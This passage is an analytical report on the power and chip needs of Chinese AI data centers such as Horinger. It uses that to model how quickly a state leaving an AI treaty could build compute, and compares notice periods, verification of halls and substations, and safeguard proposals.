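Horinger's 170 MW works out to about 2.1 kW for each of its 81,000 H100-equivalents. The table compares this with other sites, using Epoch AI's latest estimates.

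| Site | Main chips | IT power, MW | H100-equivalents | kW per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 | 2.1 |
| Ulanqab (VNET) | Huawei | 221 | 123,000 | 1.8 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 1.3 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 0.84 |
| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia | 824 | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |

Horinger therefore needs about two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same computing capacity. Each Huawei Ascend 910C draws 1.5 kW, including its share of the servers and networking, which is less than one of Nvidia's GB200 chips at Abilene. But it does only 0.76 times the work of an H100, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 do about 2.5 times the work of an H100. A builder needs more than three 910Cs to replace one B200 or B300, along with the extra servers, cables and cooling.

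Much of the difference comes from manufacturing. Smaller transistors generally need less energy each time they switch. American export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, so Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, can fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips.

These ratios are rough. Epoch AI estimated the computing capacity of the Chinese sites using assumptions about chip efficiency, so the 2.1 kW figure partly reflects those assumptions. It is also based on the chips' rated performance. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit* cites a finding by researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that a 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100. On that basis, Horinger needs about 2.5 kW to do the work of one H100.

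Newer chips won't necessarily reduce the power needed for a given amount of computing. Epoch AI expects building 6 at Horinger to use Huawei's Ascend 950DT and to add 135 MW but only 37,000 H100-equivalents, or about 3.6 kW per H100-equivalent. Huawei made the silicon in the 950 smaller than in the 910C, probably because smaller pieces are less likely to contain a defect. The 950DT has only about half the H100's performance in 8-bit arithmetic.

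China's less efficient chips use up part of its advantage in electricity. To match Colossus 2 with chips like Horinger's, China would need about 3.1 GW of IT power, and cooling and other overhead would raise the total to between 3.7 and 4.6 GW. China could spare that much generation, but it would need transformers, substations and lines for more than twice the load of Colossus 2. A queue for grid equipment would therefore delay China more than the United States for the same amount of computing.

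### How many chips there are to power

China would run out of AI chips before it ran out of generating capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents. At 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent, Huawei's output for the year would need 1.8 GW of IT power. Even at 3.6 kW and with a generous allowance for cooling, it would need less than 5 GW, while State Grid expects to have 60 GW to spare this winter. Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, and some Nvidia chips reach China, but those chips would have to draw many times as much power as Huawei's to use up the spare capacity.

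The tightest limit on Huawei's output is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor. Huawei had stockpiled foreign memory and smuggled in more, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese memory, its output could stay at about 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Huawei also relied on foreign processors. TSMC supplied 2.9 million dies, enough for about 800,000 910B chips and 1.05 million 910C chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. Huawei had sold 907,000 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Some of the computing capacity at Horinger therefore probably comes from foreign dies that Chinese factories can't yet fully replace.

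### Slow construction or too few chips?

The slow pace at Horinger has two plausible explanations. Large data centers may take about two years to build and fill, however much power is available. Or builders may have had no reason to hurry, because a hall finished early would have stood empty until chips arrived.

Construction clearly took some of the time. Building 1 took 16 months from land clearing to a complete structure, and even VNET's first building at Ulanqab took 15 months to enter service. Meta's first permanent buildings in Ohio took two to three years, so a single building at Horinger is not slow by American standards. American campuses have grown faster mainly because their owners build several large buildings at once.

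Huawei didn't do that, which suggests a shortage of chips or customers. Workers cleared the West zone in October 2023 but hadn't started its building 3 by August 2026. A company in a hurry would not leave a cleared plot unused for almost three years. The long pause at building 4 and the slower second batch at Ulanqab are also consistent with a company that is waiting.

Horinger then grew faster as chips became more plentiful. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make nearly twice as many chips in 2026 as the 800,000 it made in 2025. The campus had only one AI building running until May 2026 and should have four by the end of December, which would take it from 42 to 216 MW in about seven months.

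Chinese AI companies are also short of computing power. In July 2026, Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, stopped taking new subscribers so that it could keep serving existing ones. Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese companies rent hundreds of thousands of AI chips from Western cloud providers. They would have less need to rent if chips were available for the many empty data halls in China. In late 2025, American cloud companies were investing about seven times as much in AI data centers as Chinese ones, a gap that McGuire attributes mainly to China's lack of chips. McGuire wants to keep the export controls that cause the shortage, so he has a reason to emphasise it, but Moonshot's halt on new subscriptions also suggests a shortage.

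This explanation may be wrong. Everlyn and colleagues acknowledge that chips are scarce, but argue that the shortage has not stopped Chinese companies from building and filling AI data centers remarkably fast. Horinger had received only about 11 percent of the 910C chips sold by March 2026. Huawei makes the chips and owns the campus, so it could have filled the halls sooner by selling fewer chips to others. It may have preferred the revenue, or the campus may have lacked customers. A late substation could also explain the pause at building 4, which would make power the cause.

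Knowing when the substation went live would settle much of this. If building 4 had a live grid connection in early 2025 and was then delayed by more than a year, a lack of electricity wasn't the cause. Satellite images can show when the transformers and lines were in place, and notices from the local utility may give the day it switched them on. Server arrival dates would then show whether servers filled each hall as soon as it was ready, which would mean construction set the pace, or whether finished halls stood empty for lack of chips or customers.

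Stocks of unused chips would be just as informative. If Chinese companies had warehouses full of chips and nowhere to plug them in, buildings or power would be the limit. Cottier and Bye assumed the same four-month gap between sale and use for every building, so that gap can't show whether chips sat unused.

A sudden increase in chip supply would be the best test of the construction explanation. In December 2025 the US government announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. McGuire calculated that if Nvidia exported three million in 2026, four large Chinese companies could each receive 750,000, enough for any of them to build a data center about three times as powerful as the largest then running. If chips arrived on that scale and new sites still took two years, the construction explanation would look much stronger. But Everlyn and colleagues still described chip supply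 as constrained in September 2026, so the test has not yet happened at full scale.

Construction seems to take about 12 to 18 months per building, with much of the remaining time spent waiting for chips or customers. Horinger's slow growth is therefore a poor guide to how fast China could build if it had plenty of chips. But the faster sites don't show that China could power a gigawatt cluster quickly. The largest load at any of the sites Epoch AI has dated is 221 MW of IT power, which a few large transformers can supply. A gigawatt cluster might also need new power lines.

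DeepSeek's planned data center in Ulanqab may provide a better test. The site would be roughly one gigawatt and use Huawei chips, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, which cites Bloomberg. Part of it could start running in late 2027 or early 2028, though DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the plan. If the halls and the substation are ready before the chips, that would be strong evidence that chips are China's limit even at gigawatt scale.

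## How power waits compare with treaty notice and response time

China's AI sites have probably waited more for chips than for electricity. A state that left a treaty and switched its chip factories to AI chips could have the opposite problem, with chips sitting in warehouses because there isn't enough power to run them.

On any date, the number of chips a country can run is the smallest of three numbers: the number delivered so far, the number its available power can run, and the number its finished buildings can hold.

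running chips = min(chips delivered, available IT power ÷ power per chip, chips that finished halls can hold)

Suppose a state has 500,000 chips, power for 300,000 and hall space for 400,000. It can run only 300,000 chips, and adding chips or halls would not raise that number until it had more power.

### Three cases of open withdrawal

If a state's converted factory made chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s a month, its output would be about a third higher than Huawei's average in 2026. At Horinger's 2.1 kW per H100 equivalent, each month's chips would need 210 MW of new IT power. Cooling and losses would raise that to between 250 and 290 MW from the grid, which would require roughly one 300 MVA transformer a month.

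The table sets out the assumptions for three cases, counting months from the day the state stops complying.

| | Market case | Priority case | Prepared case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 a month from month 1 | Same | Same |
| First power | Month 44, after 15 months of studies and 128 weeks for transformers | Month 10, at ten closed aluminum smelters with new transformers | 2.5 GW of IT power connected before withdrawal |
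| First halls | Month 24 | Month 12 | 2.5 GW finished before withdrawal |
| Later growth | 420 MW of power and halls a month | 420 MW of halls a month | As in the priority case, from month 12 |

The model leaves out data centers already running under the treaty. It also assumes the factory needs no time for conversion and chips start work as soon as they have power and space. The builders add halls at twice the rate the chips need, to work through a backlog.

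| Month | Chips delivered | Running, market case | Running, priority case | Running, prepared case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 600,000 | 0 | 0 | 600,000 |
| 12 | 1.2 million | 0 | 200,000 | 1.2 million |
| 18 | 1.8 million | 0 | 1.4 million | 1.8 million |
| 24 | 2.4 million | 0 | 2.4 million | 2.4 million |

In the market case, the wait for power limits the buildup. The first halls stand empty for 20 months, and by month 44 the factory has made 4.4 million H100-equivalents that have never run. No government would pay for so many idle chips, so a state would generate power on site. New small turbines would bring the first power forward to months 30 to 36. Rented turbines could arrive much sooner, but few are available. The entire order book of xAI's main rental company, about 1,700 MW, would power roughly six months of the factory's chip output.

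In the priority case, the supply of halls limits the buildup until month 22, and the supply of chips does afterwards. The ten smelters free about 7.7 GW, or 5.5 GW of IT power, which exceeds what two years' supply of chips needs. They use about 11 percent of the Chinese aluminum industry's electricity. Their new transformers' capacity would equal about 4 percent of the high-voltage capacity that China added to its grid in 2025. If those transformers took 14 months instead of ten, the first chips would start two months later, but the totals from month 14 on would not change.

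The result depends more on how quickly the halls are built. Chinese builders seem to need 12 to 18 months for one building. If it takes 18 months, the first chips would start in month 18 and the backlog would last until month 34. If builders could add only 210 MW of halls a month, the backlog would never clear.

In the prepared case, chip supply limits the buildup throughout. The 2.5 GW of ready halls fills up in month 12, just as the first halls begun after withdrawal open. With a less efficient chip, such as Huawei's newer 950DT at an estimated 3.6 kW per H100-equivalent, the ready halls would fill in seven months and later chips would have to wait for new halls.

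Colossus 2 has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The state would have that much new capacity running, spread over several sites, in month 15 if it had prepared, month 19 with priority alone, and month 51 in the market case. Preparation therefore saves only four months over priority alone at that scale. If converting the factory took six months, preparation would save no time, because the state would reach that capacity in month 21 in both the prepared and priority cases.

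### Why power can arrive in stages

Chips that arrive monthly from a factory need 210 MW of IT power in the first month, 420 MW by the second and a gigawatt only in the fifth. The state can therefore start with whichever smelter, substation or half-empty data center is ready first, and connect the others as more chips arrive. A stockpile would be harder to use, because a million stored H100-equivalents would need 2.1 GW at once.

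Chips left idle by a late grid connection all start when it arrives, so the number running can recover completely, but the lost computing time cannot be recovered. By the end of month 24, the state runs 2.4 million H100-equivalents in both the priority and the prepared case, but with priority alone it has done only 56 percent as much computing as in the prepared case.

Waits for power help the other countries only if the danger they fear requires much more computing capacity than one large training run, such as what a state would need to match the leading countries or to run millions of AI workers. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach their draft's limit of 10^24 operations. At the same efficiency, 100,000 H100s would reach it in less than three hours and complete a run a hundred times larger in about 12 days. No wait for power would prevent one such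 run, because the first month's chips, or the data centers already running, would be enough.

### Building before the announcement

To start from the prepared case, a state would need 3 to 3.5 GW of grid connections. That would take about a dozen 300 MVA transformers, plus spares, or little more than 1 percent of what China adds to its high-voltage grid in a year. The state would also need about 25 halls of 100 MW each, which would be more conspicuous than the transformers.

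A state could build the substations and roofed halls but leave the halls unequipped. Epoch AI usually assumes that bringing a roofed building into operation takes 150 days. The state would therefore run nothing for the first five months, then start about 500,000 H100-equivalents together. From then on, it would match a state that had finished everything.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a year's delay costs a 100 MW American data center more than $500 million over its life. Empty powered halls would therefore look odd in a market economy, but not in China, where many data centers in the national hubs are mostly unused. An optimistic estimate puts idle connected capacity there at 3.5 to 4 GW, so China could be partway to the prepared case without having planned to leave a treaty.

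### Twelve months' notice or four

A treaty's notice period is the required time between a state announcing its withdrawal and being released from the terms. Scher and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose 12 months and want withdrawal to be hard. During that year, the departing state would have to disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or remove them from its territory, while inspectors watched. Other members could still act against it after it left if it tried to build superintelligence. The researchers say these terms go beyond those they readily found in earlier treaties.

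A state that obeyed would have no chips to power. A state that meant to build clusters would presumably refuse to give up its chips, and the other members would see this well before the year ended and have to decide how to respond. North Korea's case shows that a notice period can leave time for a state to reverse its withdrawal but does not guarantee that it will. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993 and changed its mind before the notice ran out, but it left for good in 2003, and sanctions did not stop its nuclear programme.

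Finke recommends four months' notice, for almost the opposite reason. In his scenario, a country outside the treaty that was previously far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and starts to build a data center. The members need to be free of the limit before the outsider catches up, so a long notice period would hurt them. He would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

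Past treaties offer precedents for both lengths. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice, START required six months, the Paris Agreement requires a year and the Washington Naval Treaty required two years. Finke's four months would be at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier survey.

Notice also gives the departing state time to build. The next table shows the priority case for a state that starts building its data halls and grid connections when it announces withdrawal, but converts its chip factory only after the notice period ends. This assumes the treaty lets the state keep the factory.

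| Notice | H100-equivalents running 12 months after notice ends | Running 24 months after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200,000 | 2.4 million |
| 4 months | 1.0 million | 2.0 million |
| 12 months | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |

Longer notice helps the other members by postponing the chips, but it does not preserve the wait for power, because the withdrawing state can build data halls during the notice period. In this example the first halls take twelve months to build, so a state that gave a full year's notice would have them ready when it left the treaty. To keep both delays, a treaty would have to forbid such construction during the notice period, or take away the chips and the factory, as Scher and colleagues propose.

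### Whether the fastest build is a fair guide

Finke bases his four-month figure on a build that matches xAI's first Colossus cluster, where conditions were unusually good. xAI had chips to install, rental turbines and an empty factory that already had 15 MW of power, according to Introl.

The cluster was also small by current standards. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since the cluster launched, and Colossus 2 now has almost 15 times the capacity that the first Colossus started with. Finke assumes that the treaty's limit is roughly what one American data center contributes to a current frontier training run, which fits a gigawatt site better than a 139 MW one. His figure of 12 months for the fastest planned gigawatt site agrees with Epoch AI's projection for Colossus 2, but Colossus 2 actually took 13 to 16 months.

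xAI's Colossus 2 got its first 200 MW in about six months, compared with around 15 months for large clusters by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, which relied on SemiAnalysis. Bisnow also reported that a gigawatt was possible three months later, but it took at least twice that long.

A record time for one site is also weak evidence of how fast a programme of many sites could be built. SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring of construction, tracked 138 data center projects due to open in 2025. Meta had the fastest single project, but its 11 projects were slower on average than the industry's. The state in the example would have to finish the equivalent of the first Colossus every month, and each one would need 50% more power if it used Huawei's chips.

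Four months is therefore a reasonable estimate for the fastest possible first cluster, but a site that could rival today's largest would take much longer. The short figure is a prudent choice for Finke's purpose, because members lose little by being free to respond early. He also assumes that members can't predict or prevent an outsider's chip purchases. If they could track the chips, they would learn of a buildup months earlier and could accept a longer notice period.

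The longer figure is the prudent choice for notice of a member's own withdrawal. Four months gives the other members little time if the departing state has already built its data-center halls. The recommendation also depends on the size of the limit, as Finke acknowledges, because small data centers take less time to build. A few hundred H100s, which would fit in an ordinary server room, could exceed a cap of 10^24 operations in a couple of months.

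### The response window in Gan's model

Gan calculates how long a leading country can stand still before a rival catches up. The rival starts six months behind and advances in two ways, through its own research and by learning from the leader. It learns quickly while the gap is wide, but less as the gap closes. If its own research runs at a steady speed a, the gap is G, and learning closes a share δ of the gap each month, then

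catch-up time = ln(1 + δG ÷ a) ÷ δ.

A six-month lead takes 12 months to erase if learning from the leader initially contributes 3.9 times as much as the rival's own research. In the full model, research accelerates as AI improves, and Gan sets the inputs so that catching up also takes 12 months at the start of a pause.

Computing capacity keeps growing during the pause. In the model, research speed grows with the square root of that capacity, so a rival that breaks the pause later does its own research faster. Its catch-up time falls to 8.61 months after one year of the pause and 5.74 months after two, even though the capability gap hasn't changed.

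The response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. The shorter the window, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for a race. A cheater caught in time also gets 1.0. Cheating stops being the better choice when the chance of being caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 percent.

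With an average of m discoveries a month and a window of w months, the chance of being caught is 1 − e^(−mw), which reaches 32 percent only if mw is at least 0.383. Each country's payoff is 1.5 higher from cooperation than from a race, but each unit of m lowers the payoff from cooperation by 27, so neither country will accept more than 0.0556 discoveries a month. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives a minimum window of 6.89 months, and in the example the window falls below this in month 18.9.

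The answer changes a lot with the payoffs and costs, which are illustrative. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation worthwhile until month 31.8, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. A rival that is six months behind but has as much computing capacity as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. The model also treats being overtaken as the loss that matters, but in one run a leader that waits out a three-year pause is overtaken, restarts and still reaches the final milestone first.

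When a country withdraws openly, the others don't have to discover it, so the 6.89-month threshold doesn't apply. They have the whole catch-up time, plus any notice, to restart. They can restart quickly if their data centers are still running. But 5.74 months would be far too short if they had scrapped their chips or needed new substations first.

Delays in restarting also make an agreement more vulnerable to secret cheating. In the model, the last month in which cooperation is worthwhile is 18.9 with no delay, 14.8 with a one-month delay, and 10.9 with a two-month delay. By the same arithmetic, a delay of more than about five months (12 minus 6.89, or 5.11) would make cooperation unworkable from the first day.

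The model also shows a weakness in relying on power waits to slow a departing state. The rival in the model catches up using already powered computing capacity that it installed during the pause. A year's wait for new data halls gives little protection if the treaty let the state build large data centers for permitted work. The waits protect other countries most when the treaty also keeps installed capacity low.

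### Counting halls and substations

A treaty could try to prevent the prepared case among its members by limiting the buildings and grid connections they may have ready. Large sites are fairly easy to count. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* had covered 86 sites by September 2026, with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, using satellite images and permits. Governments could also use inspections and utility records.

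Limiting substations would work poorly because they look much the same whether they serve an AI cluster, a city or a steelworks. China's aluminum smelters alone draw about 68 GW, around 20 times what the prepared case needs. A limit tight enough to slow an AI buildup would also have to restrict heavy industry and new housing. Members could declare large new substations and their intended customers for other members to check, but a government could still reassign a connection on the day it left the treaty.

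AI data halls are easier to tell apart from ordinary ones because their servers need much denser cooling. But a treaty that allows existing AI services also has to allow halls for them. The draft by Scher and colleagues would even add halls, because it gives members 120 days to move their larger clusters into declared facilities, and the researchers expect that some of these facilities may need extra capacity. They also see an advantage in having a few large sites, which other countries can more easily watch and, if necessary, disable.

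A limit on surplus halls would interfere less with civilian use. Members could have as much densely cooled space as their declared chips need, plus a small allowance for growth. In the example, each 210 MW of surplus holds one month of the factory's output. With an allowance of 630 MW, the state would be running 500,000 H100-equivalents in month 12 instead of 1.2 million. Bare halls would be a loophole, since builders can fit them out in about five months. Closing it would mean also counting warehouses and empty factories like the one that became the first Colossus.

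Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend monitoring both chips and data centers but relying mainly on chips. Chips are closer to the activity that a treaty restricts, and few companies can make them. Better multi-site training methods could also let many small data centers work as one, which would make limits on data-center size less effective.

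The three-input model supports that priority. Removing every prepared hall does not change the number of chips running after month 22, whereas halving the factory's capacity halves the number in the prepared case at every date. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the treaty's governing council limit yearly chip production for this reason. But a factory that runs at a quarter of its capacity under such a limit can run at full capacity after withdrawal. The limit would slow a breakout much more if members also had to remove the surplus machines.

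### Putting the data centers within a rival's reach

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a different safeguard in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it recommends rather than predicts. The United States and China would keep adding computing capacity in facilities that each side could audit, so if the deal collapsed, both could have far more capacity than before. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) treats collapse as the biggest risk of moving too slowly, noting that START and its successor lasted a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

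*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a plan to make the buildup reversible. The United States would put its new data centers in Mongolia, next door to China, and China would put its own in Canada, next door to the United States. Each owner could not expect to defend its data centers, but it could destroy them before its rival seized them, without a war between the two.

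In the model, this would remove chips, halls and power together. A state that lost a million H100-equivalents abroad would need ten months of the example factory's output to replace them, and about a year to open its first new halls at home. Keeping empty halls and spare connections at home would shorten the delay, so the siting rule would work best with a limit on surplus domestic halls.

Power would also be a problem for the host countries. Epoch AI calculates that the 30 GW needed by all the AI chips sold as of 2025 is about half of France's generating capacity and 90 percent of Britain's. Mongolia's grid is far smaller than either. The United States would have to build power plants, lines and substations in Mongolia before it could move much computing capacity there, and would face many of the waits that slow its projects at home. Canada is a more practical host and ranks among the more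 competitive countries for data centers in the Carnegie Endowment's comparison.

Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than countries with their own interests. He also doubts that vulnerable data centers would keep the peace. A rival might seize or sabotage them first, and an owner who feared this might destroy them in a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that can survive an attack, but these data centers would be valuable and easy to hit.

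Both governments could avoid foreign sites by agreeing to slower growth. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement would rather heavily restrict the supply of computing capacity than build many data centers, and thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years. With less capacity installed, there would be less to destroy if the deal failed, and a state that withdrew would have to wait for power for a larger share of the computing it wanted to run.

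Remote shutdown would also avoid the need for foreign sites. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let each side permanently disable the other's clusters, and chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. Either could disable data centers that already have power, which transformer waits cannot do. But a state that had left the treaty would not build these controls into the chips it made afterwards, so neither method could disable the 100,000 chips a month from its converted factory.
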